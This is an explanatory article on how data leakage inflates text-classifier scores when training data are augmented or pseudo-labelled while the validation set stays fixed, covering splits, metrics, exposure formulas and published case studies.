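# Data leakage when training data is augmented or pseudo-labelled and the validation set is held fixed

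## What held-out data measures and how leakage distorts it

Data leakage occurs when information from the examples used to evaluate a model enters the process of building it. The model then scores better in evaluation than it will in use. Leakage takes particular forms when practitioners enlarge a small training set automatically, by altering existing texts, generating new ones, or having a model label unlabelled texts. They usually judge the result on a validation set, which is a fixed collection of labelled examples. Keeping this set unchanged does not guarantee a sound score, because information can still leak from it when its examples are copied, read or used for scoring.

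### Training, validation and test sets

A text classifier assigns each text to a class, for instance by sorting customer messages into complaints and other messages. It learns from examples that already carry the correct class, or label. It is meant to classify messages that arrive later, so its score on texts it did not learn from is the one that matters. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a nearest-neighbour model, which stores its training examples and gives each new item the label of the most similar stored one. Each training item is most similar to itself, so the model scores perfectly on its training data, however badly it does on new items.

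Practitioners therefore hold some labelled examples back. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes the usual split into three sets. The learning program uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, which are its internal numerical values. Practitioners keep the validation set out of training and use it to choose between models or settings, such as the type of model, when to stop training, and how many altered copies to make of each text. They keep the test set out of both training and choosing, and compute the reported score on it. The validation and test sets together make up the evaluation data.

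A team needs two held-out sets, one for choosing a model and one for estimating its error. If the team compares ten models on the validation set and keeps the best, the winner probably owes part of its lead to luck with those particular texts, and that luck will not carry over to new ones. Sasse and colleagues state the general rule: every decision based on data requires further data, not used in that decision, to estimate the error correctly. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) point out in *Don't Push the Button!* that much of the literature calls the test set a "validation set". A team that uses its only held-out set both to choose a model and to report the winning score has a validation set and no test set, even if it calls that set a test set.

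When labelled examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them by using each one for both training and scoring, but never in the same round. For example, a practitioner might split 1,000 labelled messages into five groups, or folds, of 200, train a model on four folds and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every fold has been held out once, then average the five scores. These scores are not independent, since the models share most of their training data. If the practitioner also wants to use cross-validation to choose settings, they have to run a second cross-validation inside each training portion so that the outer fold doesn't influence the choice. This is called nested cross-validation. Using a fixed validation set is equivalent to running a single round. It takes less compute and makes results from different months comparable, but every comparison then depends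 on the same few hundred texts.

A held-out score estimates performance in one kind of future use, and Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new in that use before splitting the data. If a classifier will be used on messages from new customers, but the training and validation sets contain messages from the same customers, the score measures performance on an easier task. A group split prevents this by keeping all related examples (altered copies of one text, duplicates, one author's texts) in the same set. Sasse and colleagues make the same point about brain-imaging data, where putting one twin in training and the other in testing is close to duplicating a sample with some noise. Splitting a text and its altered copy between the two sets has a similar effect.

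### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose a validation set holds 100 messages, 20 of them complaints, and a model's predictions come out as follows.

| | Predicted complaint | Predicted other |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual complaint** | 15 | 5 |
| **Actual other** | 10 | 70 |

The model is right 85 times out of 100, so its accuracy is 0.85. This somewhat overstates how good the model is, because a model that always answered "other" would reach 0.80 without finding any complaints.

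Precision is the share of complaint predictions that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of actual complaints that the model finds, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so high precision alone does not give a good F1. A precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with equal weight. The class "other" has a precision of 70/75 and a recall of 70/80, which gives an F1 of 0.90, and the macro F1 is about 0.785. The model that always predicts "other" has a macro F1 of 0.44 if its F1 for complaints counts as zero.

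Most classifiers compute a score for each text and then apply a threshold to it, and these measures depend on that threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written ROC-AUC), needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen complaint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen message that isn't a complaint, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Studies of tabular data (rows and columns of measurements rather than texts) often report AUC.

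The mix of classes in the evaluation data can change F1 without changing AUC. Baygin and colleagues work through an example with the same classifier and threshold in two populations. F1 is 0.79 when half the cases are positive and 0.56 when 5% are, while AUC is 0.934 in both. Balancing the classes in a validation set can therefore raise F1 without leakage or a better model.

### Augmentation and pseudo-labelling

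Augmentation adds training examples by altering existing ones or generating new ones. A real example is an original, and an altered copy of it is a variant. Pseudo-labelling adds real texts that have no labels. One model, the teacher, assigns each text a pseudo-label, and a second model, the student, trains on that label as if it were true. The table starts from the complaint "The delivery was late and the driver was rude."

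| Method | What happens | Resulting training example |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap | A program replaces some words with synonyms | "The delivery was delayed and the driver was impolite." |
| Back-translation | A translation system turns the text into another language and back | "The delivery came late and the driver was unfriendly." |
| Oversampling | A program repeats or synthesises examples of a rare class to balance the classes | "The delivery was late and the driver was rude." (four more times) |
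| Generated text | A language model writes a new text for a given class | "My parcel came two days after the promised date and nobody apologised." |
| Pseudo-labelling | A teacher labels a real, unlabelled text | "Third week and I am still waiting for my order." (pseudo-label: complaint) |

Each of these new examples comes from an original example, a model that wrote its text, or a model that labelled it. Evaluation data may have fed into any of these sources.

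### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of leakage as bringing in knowledge of the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target is whatever the model has to predict, which in text classification is the label. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) defines leaked information by time, as information that would not legitimately be available at the moment of prediction. A new message arrives unlabelled, and unless real messages repeat, the training set contains no near copy of it with the correct label. A validation score that depended on such help therefore measures performance under conditions the model will not meet in use.

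This broad definition includes features that give the answer away, such as a record of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) takes this example from the medical literature. When the training data grow and the evaluation data stay fixed, it is enough to define leakage as any flow of information from evaluation data into training or selection that would not be available in real use. Contamination is the kind of leakage in which evaluation items, or close versions of them, are in the training data. A pipeline without contamination can still leak, because a score or pseudo-label can convey something about an evaluation text even if no copy of the text enters the training data.

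The same step can be a leak in one project and legitimate in another, depending on how the model will be used in practice. An archive that wants to classify a closed collection already has every text it will ever need to classify, so it can fairly use transductive evaluation, in which the method has access to the test texts, but not their labels, before making predictions. Apicella and colleagues argue that several practices that count as leakage for a model meant for new data are harmless in this setting. Giving the method access to the test labels is a fault in either setting.

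Inflation is the score with leakage minus the score of the same pipeline without it. If the leaky version reaches a macro F1 of 0.84 and the clean version 0.79, inflation is 0.05, or five points. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Sharma and Roth, 2026) measures leakage by such a paired difference, using AUC on tabular data. Inflation can be zero or slightly negative when a leak gives the model nothing it can exploit, and a clean score near the maximum leaves little room for inflation. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is sound. Repeating the runs doesn't help much, because if the same leak is present in every run, the runs will agree with each other and their average will be a stable estimate of the score with leakage, not the clean score.

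### Three routes out of an unchanged file

Suppose a team splits its 1,000 messages into 800 for training and 200 for validation, and saves the 200 in a read-only file. Information about the validation messages can still reach the model by three routes. Copies of them can enter the training data. A model trained on validation messages can write or label new training examples. People or programs can also make choices based on validation scores.

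The copying usually happens by accident. A colleague writes an augmentation script, runs it on the original file of 1,000 messages instead of the 800 training messages, and adds the output to the training set. The training set now contains "The delivery was delayed and the driver was impolite", a paraphrase of the validation message about the late delivery, with the same label. Sharma deliberately created the simplest form of this leakage in tabular data by adding exact copies of a fifth of the test rows to the training set and leaving the test set unchanged. Synthetic examples can have the same effect less visibly. SMOTE, a common oversampling method, creates each new example between a rare-class example and one of its nearest neighbours. Apicella and colleagues warn that the neighbour may be an evaluation item if the program runs on the whole dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy of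 eight leakage types lists both duplicates and oversampling before the split.

Validation data can leak through a model even when the split is correct. Suppose the 1,000 messages come from a public dataset that was in a language model's training text. When the team asks the model for new complaints, it may return some of the 200 validation messages, or paraphrases of them, even though the team's scripts never opened the validation file. Apicella and colleagues describe the general problem for pre-trained models: public datasets often contain parts of one another, so a model may already have been trained on the data a team sets aside for evaluation. With pseudo-labelling, the leak can be harder to find. To get the best possible teacher, a team might train it on all 1,000 labelled messages, have it label 50,000 others, and train the student on those and the 800 training messages. The student's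 training data then contains no validation text, but the teacher learned from the validation labels, and its pseudo-labels for similar messages will tend to reflect them.

Choosing a model by its validation score passes on information about the validation labels, even though no validation text enters the training data. Suppose a search program trains one model for each of forty augmentation settings, scores all forty on the 200 validation messages and keeps the best. If there are only two classes and two models differ in their prediction for a single message, the difference between their accuracies reveals that message's label. Validation sets are meant to be used for choosing models, but it is a mistake to present the winning score as an estimate for new messages or to let the test set guide the choice as well.

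Not everyone counts repeated selection on the same held-out data as leakage. Apicella and colleagues classify it as evaluation bias because, they argue, no knowledge passes from the evaluation data to the training stage. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page of software documentation, counts it as leakage because each round of selection reveals a little about the test set through its scores, even if the test data are otherwise kept separate. Apicella and colleagues' objection has some force when the choice is between finished models. It is weaker for augmentation and pseudo-labelling, where the scores are used to choose settings that determine what goes into the training set, such as how many variants to make and which pseudo-labels to accept. The broader definition of leakage fits these cases better.

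### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. All 22 found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, because fields use different terms for the same mistake, which makes a systematic search difficult, and because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. They have since kept a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields when it was updated in May 2024. This seems to be the latest count, as Roth still gives 648 in May 2026. DataEval's figure of 329 papers comes from a 2022 preprint of the survey.

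These are counts of known cases and do not give a rate. The share of papers with pitfalls varies between the reviews on the list, from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging; a review on law found them in 156 of 171. Most of the 30 fields are medical. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, attribute this to medicine checking its published work more carefully than other fields do, and they suspect that the total is "a vast underestimate". The list has no estimate for pipelines that augment or pseudo-label text and no separate entry for text classification, although researchers who re-evaluated published hate-speech classifiers found leakage in that literature too.

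## Setting aside and freezing the validation and test sets

To freeze its evaluation data, a team draws the validation and test sets once, before any augmentation or pseudo-labelling, and leaves their texts and labels unchanged from then on. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises researchers to do this at the very start of a project. They should also avoid looking closely at the test data while exploring the dataset, because whatever they notice there can shape the model. The procedure has five steps:

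1. Remove or group duplicates.
2. Decide what will be new in real use, and choose a split that matches.
3. Draw the sets.
4. Record the item identifiers and a hash of each file.
5. Restrict access to the test labels.

The team should handle duplicates first, because a random split would put copies of some records in both the training and held-out data. Baygin and colleagues recommend deduplicating before the split and keeping each source record in one group with everything derived from it. If the same complaint appears twice because two colleagues exported overlapping months, the team can delete one copy. Deleting template messages that many customers really send would change the natural mix of texts, so the team can instead group messages by template and keep each group in one set. The score then estimates performance on messages with new templates. If two copies have different labels, someone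 has to settle the label before the split.

### Matching the split to real use

A random split is enough if the classifier will handle more messages from the same customers and the same period, as when a team labels part of an archive by hand and has the model classify the rest. If the messages will come from new customers, the team should split by author, which also prevents a model from scoring higher by recognising a prolific author. If the classifier will handle next year's messages, the validation set should be later than the training set, and the test set later still. If it will handle messages from new customers next year, the team should split by both author and date.

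Texts by the same author carry less independent evidence than their number suggests. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective number of items:

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of items, m the average number per group, and ρ the correlation between items in the same group. With 200 messages from 40 customers and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of messages is about 91. A validation set with a few messages from each of many customers therefore has a larger effective number than a set of the same size from only a few customers.

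How much a time split changes the score depends on the data. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, point out that a model can look strong on held-out data from its training period and still fail on later data. They cite an earlier benchmark in which performance on classifying scientific papers fell by roughly 20% under a time split. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of click prediction rather than text, using a random split instead of a time split raised AUC by about 0.014 at one date and changed it by less than 0.001 at the other date tested. A team can't know in advance how large its own gap will be. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls for a time split in any study that makes a claim about future performance.

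The date used to sort the data can itself introduce bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) sorts a dataset of finished trials by completion date. Sorting by start date would have filled the validation and test sets with short trials, because long trials that started equally late had not yet finished. A complaints team has the same problem if staff label each message only when they close the case, since the newest labelled messages will be from cases that were quick to resolve.

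A time split doesn't remove every shortcut either. According to lewtun's *20_newsgroups*, the 20 Newsgroups collection of about 18,000 online posts on 20 topics has a standard split at a specific date. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows that a classifier loses much of its F1 on this collection when headers, signatures and quoted replies are removed from the test posts. Its macro F1 falls to 0.77 when they are removed from the training posts too.

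Even a carefully chosen split tends to give an optimistic score. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compares scores from several kinds of split with performance on new samples in language tasks. Random splits gave the most optimistic scores, and the datasets' standard splits were slightly less optimistic. Splitting by sentence length, or so that the training and test data differed as much as possible, gave closer estimates, but error on new samples still tended to be higher than estimated.

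### Drawing, recording and locking the sets

With a random or group split, it helps to stratify, which means keeping the share of each class about equal across the sets. Baygin and colleagues give the example of an 18-item held-out set that should contain about three positives. By chance it may contain only one, and a model can then get 17 of 18 items right, but that score is almost no evidence of how well it finds positives. With a time split, the team shouldn't force the shares to match. If complaints have become more common, the later sets should reflect that.

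A team that plans to generate texts also has to split the source material used to generate them. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a classifier for Portuguese legal communications whose training data are mostly synthetic. Its developers divided the themes, vocabulary, templates and invented organisations into separate portions for training, validation, selection and testing. No item or paraphrase of it appears in more than one portion, so memorising phrasings from the training portion does not improve a model's scores on the others.

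The team then saves a list of the identifiers in each set so that augmentation and labelling scripts can exclude those items. It also saves a hash of each file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if even one character does. The record for 20 Newsgroups on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes a version number, the number of examples in each split and a checksum (a hash used to detect changes) of the original download. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody has edited the file, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because copying a text out of the file leaves the hash unchanged.

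Lones warns that when anyone can open a test set, nobody can assume that others have kept it out of training. A simple arrangement is for someone outside the modelling work to hold the test labels, receive the final predictions and return the score. Baygin and colleagues prohibit any inspection of the test set that leads to a change in the pipeline.

Withholding test labels can also shift the problem to the validation set. The test labels of ImageNet, a large image benchmark, are not public, and Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) observe in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers commonly use the ImageNet validation set as a test set.

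### Real texts and human labels

The frozen sets should contain real texts, not augmented variants. A model can adapt to the peculiarities of augmented text, and Lones notes that a test set with the same peculiarities won't reveal this. On a validation set of back-translated complaints, for example, a model would score higher for handling the translation system's phrasing.

Validation and test labels should come from people who haven't seen a model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from community conversations using 20 themes. Five workers read each excerpt, and the majority label counted as the truth. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers were the same both times. The themes were subjective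 and the unaided workers often disagreed, so the effect may be smaller for clear-cut classes. It matters for pseudo-labelling because, if GPT-4 is the teacher and reviewers saw its suggestions while labelling the validation set, the student gets credit for repeating any of the teacher's mistakes that the reviewers accepted.

Labels that nobody reviews can distort a score in either direction. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), a simulation of medical diagnosis, found that the bias depends strongly on how common the class is. Suppose a language model labels 1,000 texts, finding 90% of the positives and wrongly flagging 5% of the negatives. If 20 texts are truly positive, it labels 18 of them and 49 negatives as positive. A perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 18/67, or 27%. If 500 texts were truly positive, its apparent recall would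 be 95%.

Pseudo-labels can still go into the training set. In *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, one classifier averaged a macro F1 of 25% when trained on the small human-labelled set alone and 35% when trained on GPT's labels for 48,389 texts. Because humans labelled the test set, this gain can't simply reflect closer agreement with GPT's labels.

### Natural class proportions

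The table shows how a classifier that finds 80% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives would perform on two evaluation sets of 1,000 texts each.

| | 10% positive | 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Positives found** | 80 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| **Negatives wrongly flagged** | 45 of 900 | 25 of 500 |
| **Precision** | 80/125 = 64% | 400/425 = 94% |
| **Recall** | 80% | 80% |
| **F1, positive class** | 71% | 86% |
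| **Macro F1** | 84% | 87% |

Balancing the evaluation data raises F1 on the positive class by 15 points, with the same classifier and no copied texts. Macro F1 rises by less because F1 on the negative class falls. *TESSERACT* (2024) warns of the same effect in malware detection, where test sets with an unrealistic share of malware inflate precision and therefore F1. A team can balance its training set if that helps the model, but the evaluation data should keep the class proportions found in real use.

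Those proportions can be extreme. Hate speech makes up between 5.8% and 31.6% of each tweet dataset examined in *Hate Speech Detection* (2018). *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took random samples of all tweets posted on one day in 2022, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. At that share, the classifier in the table would have a precision of about 10% and an F1 of 18%. *HateDay* also tested public models, whose average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) had a mean of 9.4% on the random samples and 40% on academic datasets. Class proportions explain only part of this gap, because the models also confused offensive tweets with hateful ones, and the academic datasets emphasised different target groups.

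Natural proportions are expensive when a class is rare. A random sample of 500 tweets would contain three or four hateful ones. A team may then have to include extra positives and correct the precision afterwards, for which *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a formula:

adjusted precision = a × TP / (a × TP + b × FP)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, a is the real share of positives divided by their share in the test set, and b is the same ratio for negatives. For the balanced set above and a real share of 10%, a is 0.2 and b is 1.8. The adjusted precision is 80/(80 + 45), again 64%. The correction requires a good estimate of the real share. It also assumes that the positives and negatives in the set are typical of their classes, so it fails if someone picked unusually easy ones.

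### Synthetic and perturbed evaluation sets

Altered or synthetic texts are useful as separate robustness tests. A team might add spelling mistakes to the validation messages and see how far the score drops, or write short cases that target known weaknesses. These scores shouldn't be averaged into the main one. The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested had an average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of such cases, but 9.4% on real tweets. Hard splits of real texts are another option. *Splytters* (2026) presents a software library for making them, and its eight methods ranked in a similar order of difficulty across five text-classification datasets.

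The case for synthetic validation data is strongest when labels are very scarce. Hu, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Synthetic Data as Validation*, had only five real scans for validating a model that outlines liver tumours. They added artificial tumours to 50 healthy scans and found that this larger set was better for picking the version of the model that worked on unseen patients. For text, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *RoSE*, compared six language models as generators of training data by training a small classifier on each model's texts and scoring it on the texts from the other five. This method picked the best generator in 20 of 33 combinations of task and language, and the average loss from wrong choices was 0.76 points of F1.

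Both teams used real, human-labelled data to evaluate their choices. A synthetic validation set can help rank candidates, but its scores don't estimate performance on real texts. A team with very few labelled texts could therefore use synthetic data to choose between candidates and save some of its labelled texts for the test set.

### When to change a frozen set

Label errors are the most common reason to change a frozen set. Northcutt and colleagues used a model to flag suspicious labels in well-known test sets and asked five people to check each one. They confirmed errors in 1.1% of the labels in 20 Newsgroups and 2.9% of those in IMDB film reviews. For Amazon reviews, they checked only a sample of the flagged labels and estimated an error rate of 3.9%. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports error rates of 6% to 21% in the datasets it examines. Correcting labels can change scores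 substantially on difficult items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 image models on a benchmark of images that earlier models had failed on. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the researchers also accepted corrected answers.

The way a team looks for label errors can favour one model. If the team rechecks only the items that its newest model got "wrong", every correction will help that model, while errors that the model reproduced will stay in the set. Reviewers should work without seeing any model's answer and also check a random sample of items on which the model and the label agree. Automatically flagged labels still need human review, since only about half of those in Northcutt and colleagues' study turned out to be errors.

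Drift, a change over time in the texts or their labels, is another reason. The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the class proportions have shifted, the team may be able to reweight the existing set. If new products or vocabulary have appeared, it needs to collect new texts. If the definition of a complaint has changed, it has to relabel the old texts. Holzinger and Colletti score every model on data from every period and arrange the results in a grid, which shows how a model's performance changes over time and how models compare within one period. A team can do the same by keeping its old validation set and adding a new one.

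The third reason is known exposure of the held-out data. If a few validation texts turn up in the training data, the team can remove them from training and retrain, leaving the frozen set unchanged. If it can't retrain, for instance because a language model had already seen the texts, it should exclude those texts when evaluating every model it compares. Baygin and colleagues recommend getting a new test set once test scores have guided a decision. The old one can still serve as validation data.

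After any change to the set, the team should give it a new version number and hash, keep the old version, and rescore the earlier models. Suppose last month's model had a macro F1 of 0.79 on version 1 and this month's has 0.82 on version 2. If last month's model scores 0.81 on version 2, only one point of the three-point difference is a real gain. If only labels were corrected, the team can recompute the old scores from saved predictions. If texts were added, it has to run the old models on them, and those models must not have trained on them. The added texts should therefore be newly labelled, because texts moved from the old training set would give the earlier models an unfair advantage.

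## Augmenting only after the split

Once a team has frozen its evaluation data, it should augment only the training data. If it augments before splitting, versions of the same message end up in both sets, and the model scores higher because it recognises messages it has already seen with different wording. The table compares the two orders for 1,000 messages, with two variants of each and a fifth of the data held out for testing.

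| Step | Augment, then split (wrong) | Split, then augment (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Augment all 1,000 messages, giving 3,000 texts | Split the 1,000 messages into 800 and 200 |
| 2 | Split the 3,000 texts at random into 2,400 and 600 | Augment the 800 messages, giving 2,400 texts |
| 3 | Train on the 2,400 texts | Train on the 2,400 texts |
| 4 | Score on 600 texts, about 576 of which have another version in training | Score on 200 messages, none of which has another version in training |

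If the validation file is frozen but the script augments the old file of 1,000 messages, the training set holds 800 originals and 2,000 variants, including two of every validation message. Counting the rows would reveal this, because the training set should have 2,400, not 2,800.

In each round of cross-validation, the team should augment only the training folds and leave the held-out fold untouched. A word swap, or back-translation with a ready-made system, depends on only one message, so the team can make all these variants once and then, in each round, load only those whose originals are in the training folds. SMOTE has to run again in every round because it uses neighbouring examples, and so does any generator that the team fits to its own data.

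The same rule applies to splits within the training set. Some training programs set aside a tenth of the training file to decide when to stop. If the file already contains variants, most texts in that tenth have another version in the rest, and the model's score on the tenth can keep improving while it is only memorising. The team should use its frozen validation set to decide when to stop, or split the originals again before augmenting.

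### Tracking the source of each variant

To keep versions together, each row needs the identifier of the original it came from. An original carries its own identifier.

| Row | Source | Method | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | Original | "The delivery was late and the driver was rude." |
| 17a | 17 | Word swap | "The delivery was delayed and the driver was impolite." |
| 17b | 17 | Back-translation | "The delivery came late and the driver was unfriendly." |

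If a program alters a text that is already a variant, the new text keeps the identifier of the original text. If the team split its data by customer, each variant should also carry the customer's identifier. Before each training run, a script can compare the source identifiers in the training set with those in the evaluation data and stop the run if any appear in both.

Some new examples have several sources. SMOTE combines two existing examples, and a language model may be given five complaints and write a sixth. Such a row should carry the identifiers of all its sources and enter the training set only if every source is a training example. Otherwise, the overlap grows quickly with the number of sources. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, ran SMOTE on a whole table of telecom customers before splitting it 80/20. In the resulting training set, 36.6% of the synthetic rows had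 at least one parent in the test set. This is close to the 36% expected by chance, since the probability that both parents fall outside a 20% test set is 0.8², or 64%. With five sources per text, the expected share would be 67%.

### Datasets that arrive already augmented

Public datasets sometimes include augmented variants alongside the originals. If the originals are marked, the simplest remedy is to delete the variants, split the originals and augment the training part again. A team that wants to keep the supplied variants needs a group split, which samples source identifiers at random instead of rows. Libraries such as scikit-learn have splitting functions that accept a column of group identifiers. After the split, the team deletes the variants from the evaluation side to score the model on real texts only. If someone oversampled a rare class before publishing the data, deleting the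 variants also restores that class's natural share of the evaluation set.

When the identifiers are missing, file names or row order may show which texts belong together. Otherwise the team has to group texts by similarity, which finds word swaps easily but can miss loose paraphrases. A group split rarely works after SMOTE, because each synthetic row links two original rows, and these links can join most of the rare class into one group that cannot be divided. The team then has to go back to the original data.

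More and Bradbury (2025), in *Assessing Data Augmentation-Induced Bias in Training and Testing of Machine Learning Models*, used a group split on a dataset of this kind, keeping all versions of an item on the same side. The dataset contains "flaky" software tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, and the task is to classify each test by the cause of its flakiness. An earlier team had made two variants of most of the tests by changing names and constants in the code and adding unused variables. Average F1 was 48% for a model trained and tested on the originals, and 60% with the variants added.

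This 12-point gain doesn't show how much augmentation helped, because the test set changed too. The first model's test set contained only originals, while about two thirds of the second model's 218 test items were variants. A fair comparison would have scored both models on the same originals.

### How many test items have a sibling in training

Suppose a dataset contains m versions of each original, counting the original itself, and a random split sends each version to the test set with probability p, independently of the others. Take any text in the test set. It has m − 1 siblings, meaning other versions of the same original. They are all in the test set too with probability p^(m−1), and otherwise at least one is in training. The exposure, or share of test items with a sibling in training, is therefore:

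exposure = 1 − p^(m−1)

| Versions of each original | 10% test share | 15% test share | 20% test share | 50% test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 90% | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| **3** | 99% | 97.75% | 96% | 75% |
| **5** | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.84% | 93.75% |

Even one variant per original exposes most of the test set at the usual split sizes. Exposure rises as the test share shrinks, so it is higher in ten-fold cross-validation than in five-fold. Tupkušić and Blagus (2022), in *Preoptimistične ocene točnosti napovednih modelov*, a Slovenian paper on over-optimistic accuracy estimates, analyse the probability of exposure for oversampling by copying and point out that it also rises as the rare class gets rarer. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data, balancing the classes takes about nine copies of each rare item. Exposure is then practically 100% in the rare class and zero in the common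 class, which has no copies.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, work through a case with three versions and a 15% test share. They examined a published classifier whose developers had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data. By their calculation, a hateful tweet has a 38% probability of landing on both sides, and they use this figure as the share of hateful test tweets that a classifier could recognise from training. The 38% is correct as a share of all tripled tweets, but most of those never appear in the test set. For 1,000 tripled tweets, the expected numbers are:

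- 614 tweets have all three copies in training.
- 383 tweets have copies on both sides.
- 3 tweets have all three copies in the test set.

The test set holds about 450 of the 3,000 copies. Only about 10 of them come from the 3 tweets whose copies are all in the test set. Each of the other roughly 440 has another copy of the same tweet in the training set, which matches the formula's 97.75% of test copies.

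The difference matters for the example that Arango and colleagues build on it. They imagine a classifier that learns nothing about language and only checks whether a test tweet also occurs in the training set. It labels the tweet "hate" if it does, because only hateful tweets have copies, and "non-hate" otherwise. Using 38% as the recall for hateful tweets, they calculate an average F1 of 66% on balanced classes.

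Suppose the test set has 1,000 tweets, half of them hateful. With the correct exposure, the lookup classifier finds 489 of the 500 hateful tweets and labels the other 11 "non-hate". It labels all 500 non-hateful tweets correctly. The hateful class has 100% precision and 97.8% recall, and the other class has 97.8% precision (500/511) and 100% recall. F1 is 98.9% for both classes, so macro F1 is about 99%. The original calculation therefore understates the case against oversampling first. On new tweets, the same classifier would label everything "non-hate" and have a macro F1 of 33%.

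### Why trained models gain less than a lookup table

Real classifiers don't gain 66 points from this mistake. When Arango and colleagues moved the oversampling after the split, the macro F1 of the hate-speech classifier fell by about 15 points. Exposure shows how many items a leak can affect, but the effect on the score also depends on how much better the model does on those items. For recall, the relation is simple:

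inflation in recall = exposure × (recall on exposed items − recall on new items)

The lookup classifier has a recall of 100% on exposed items and 0% on new ones, so it gains the full 97.75 points. A trained model that finds 95% of exposed hateful tweets and 78% of new ones would gain less, 0.9775 × 17 or about 17 points, because it already finds most of the new ones.

Models also differ in how well they memorise. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, has much less capacity to fit individual training examples than a large neural network. In Roy's tabular data, running SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 15 points for logistic regression and by 30 points for a small neural network. The other eight models, all based on decision trees, gained 23 to 30 points.

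The effect of a leak also depends on the kind of variant. An exact copy gives a model the answer if it has memorised the training example, but a back-translated message helps only if the model treats the two wordings alike. A lookup table that requires an exact match would gain nothing from paraphrases, while a language model trained to represent similar sentences in similar ways could gain a lot.

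More and Bradbury measured this advantage directly in a second experiment on flaky tests. They trained a classifier built on CodeBERT, a language model for program code, on 295 originals and no variants. They then tested it on 74 new originals and on 717 variants that they describe as versions of the training items.

| Cause of flakiness | New items | F1 on new items | F1 on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
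| Waiting for another process | 26 | 61% | 69% |
| Unordered collections | 7 | 75% | 88% |
| Concurrency | 9 | 40% | 52% |
| Time | 8 | 57% | 69% |
| Test order | 24 | 86% | 81% |
| **Average** | | **64%** | **72%** |

The model scored 8 points higher on the variants on average, but it scored lower on them for tests that depend on the order in which they run. The direction is plausible, but the size is uncertain. In the smallest category, one item changes recall by 14 points. The first experiment also included a model trained on originals and tested on unseen originals, and its average F1 was 48%, compared with 64% here. This 16-point difference between two runs of nearly the same design is twice the measured effect.

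The variants may not all belong to training items either. At two variants each, 295 originals could have produced at most 590, not 717. The counts in the two experiments suggest that about a fifth of the variants came from the 74 new items. If so, the average for true training variants is probably a little higher than 72%, and the gap a little wider than 8 points. The variants also kept most of the code unchanged, so the result may not apply to paraphrased messages.

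### Oversampling before the split in tabular data

The largest comparisons of the two orders use tabular data rather than text. Santos, Soares and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets*, tested 15 oversampling methods on 86 datasets with five-fold cross-validation. Average test scores were higher on every measure when they oversampled before splitting the data. They also compared training AUC with test AUC, and the table gives the difference for some of the methods.

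| Oversampling method | Oversample, then split | Split, then oversample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| SMOTE | 0.023 | 0.087 |
| Random copies | 0.018 | 0.097 |
| Random copies within clusters | 0.011 | 0.112 |

Training scores were similar in both orders, so the change in the gap between training and test scores roughly measures how much oversampling before the split inflated the test scores. The change was about 0.06 for SMOTE, 0.08 for random copies and 0.10 for copies within clusters. A large gap is normally a sign of overfitting, which means the model has fitted peculiarities of the training data that don't carry over to new data. Oversampling before the split removes this sign. Copying within clusters produced the smallest gap of the three methods when done before the split, but the largest when done after it.

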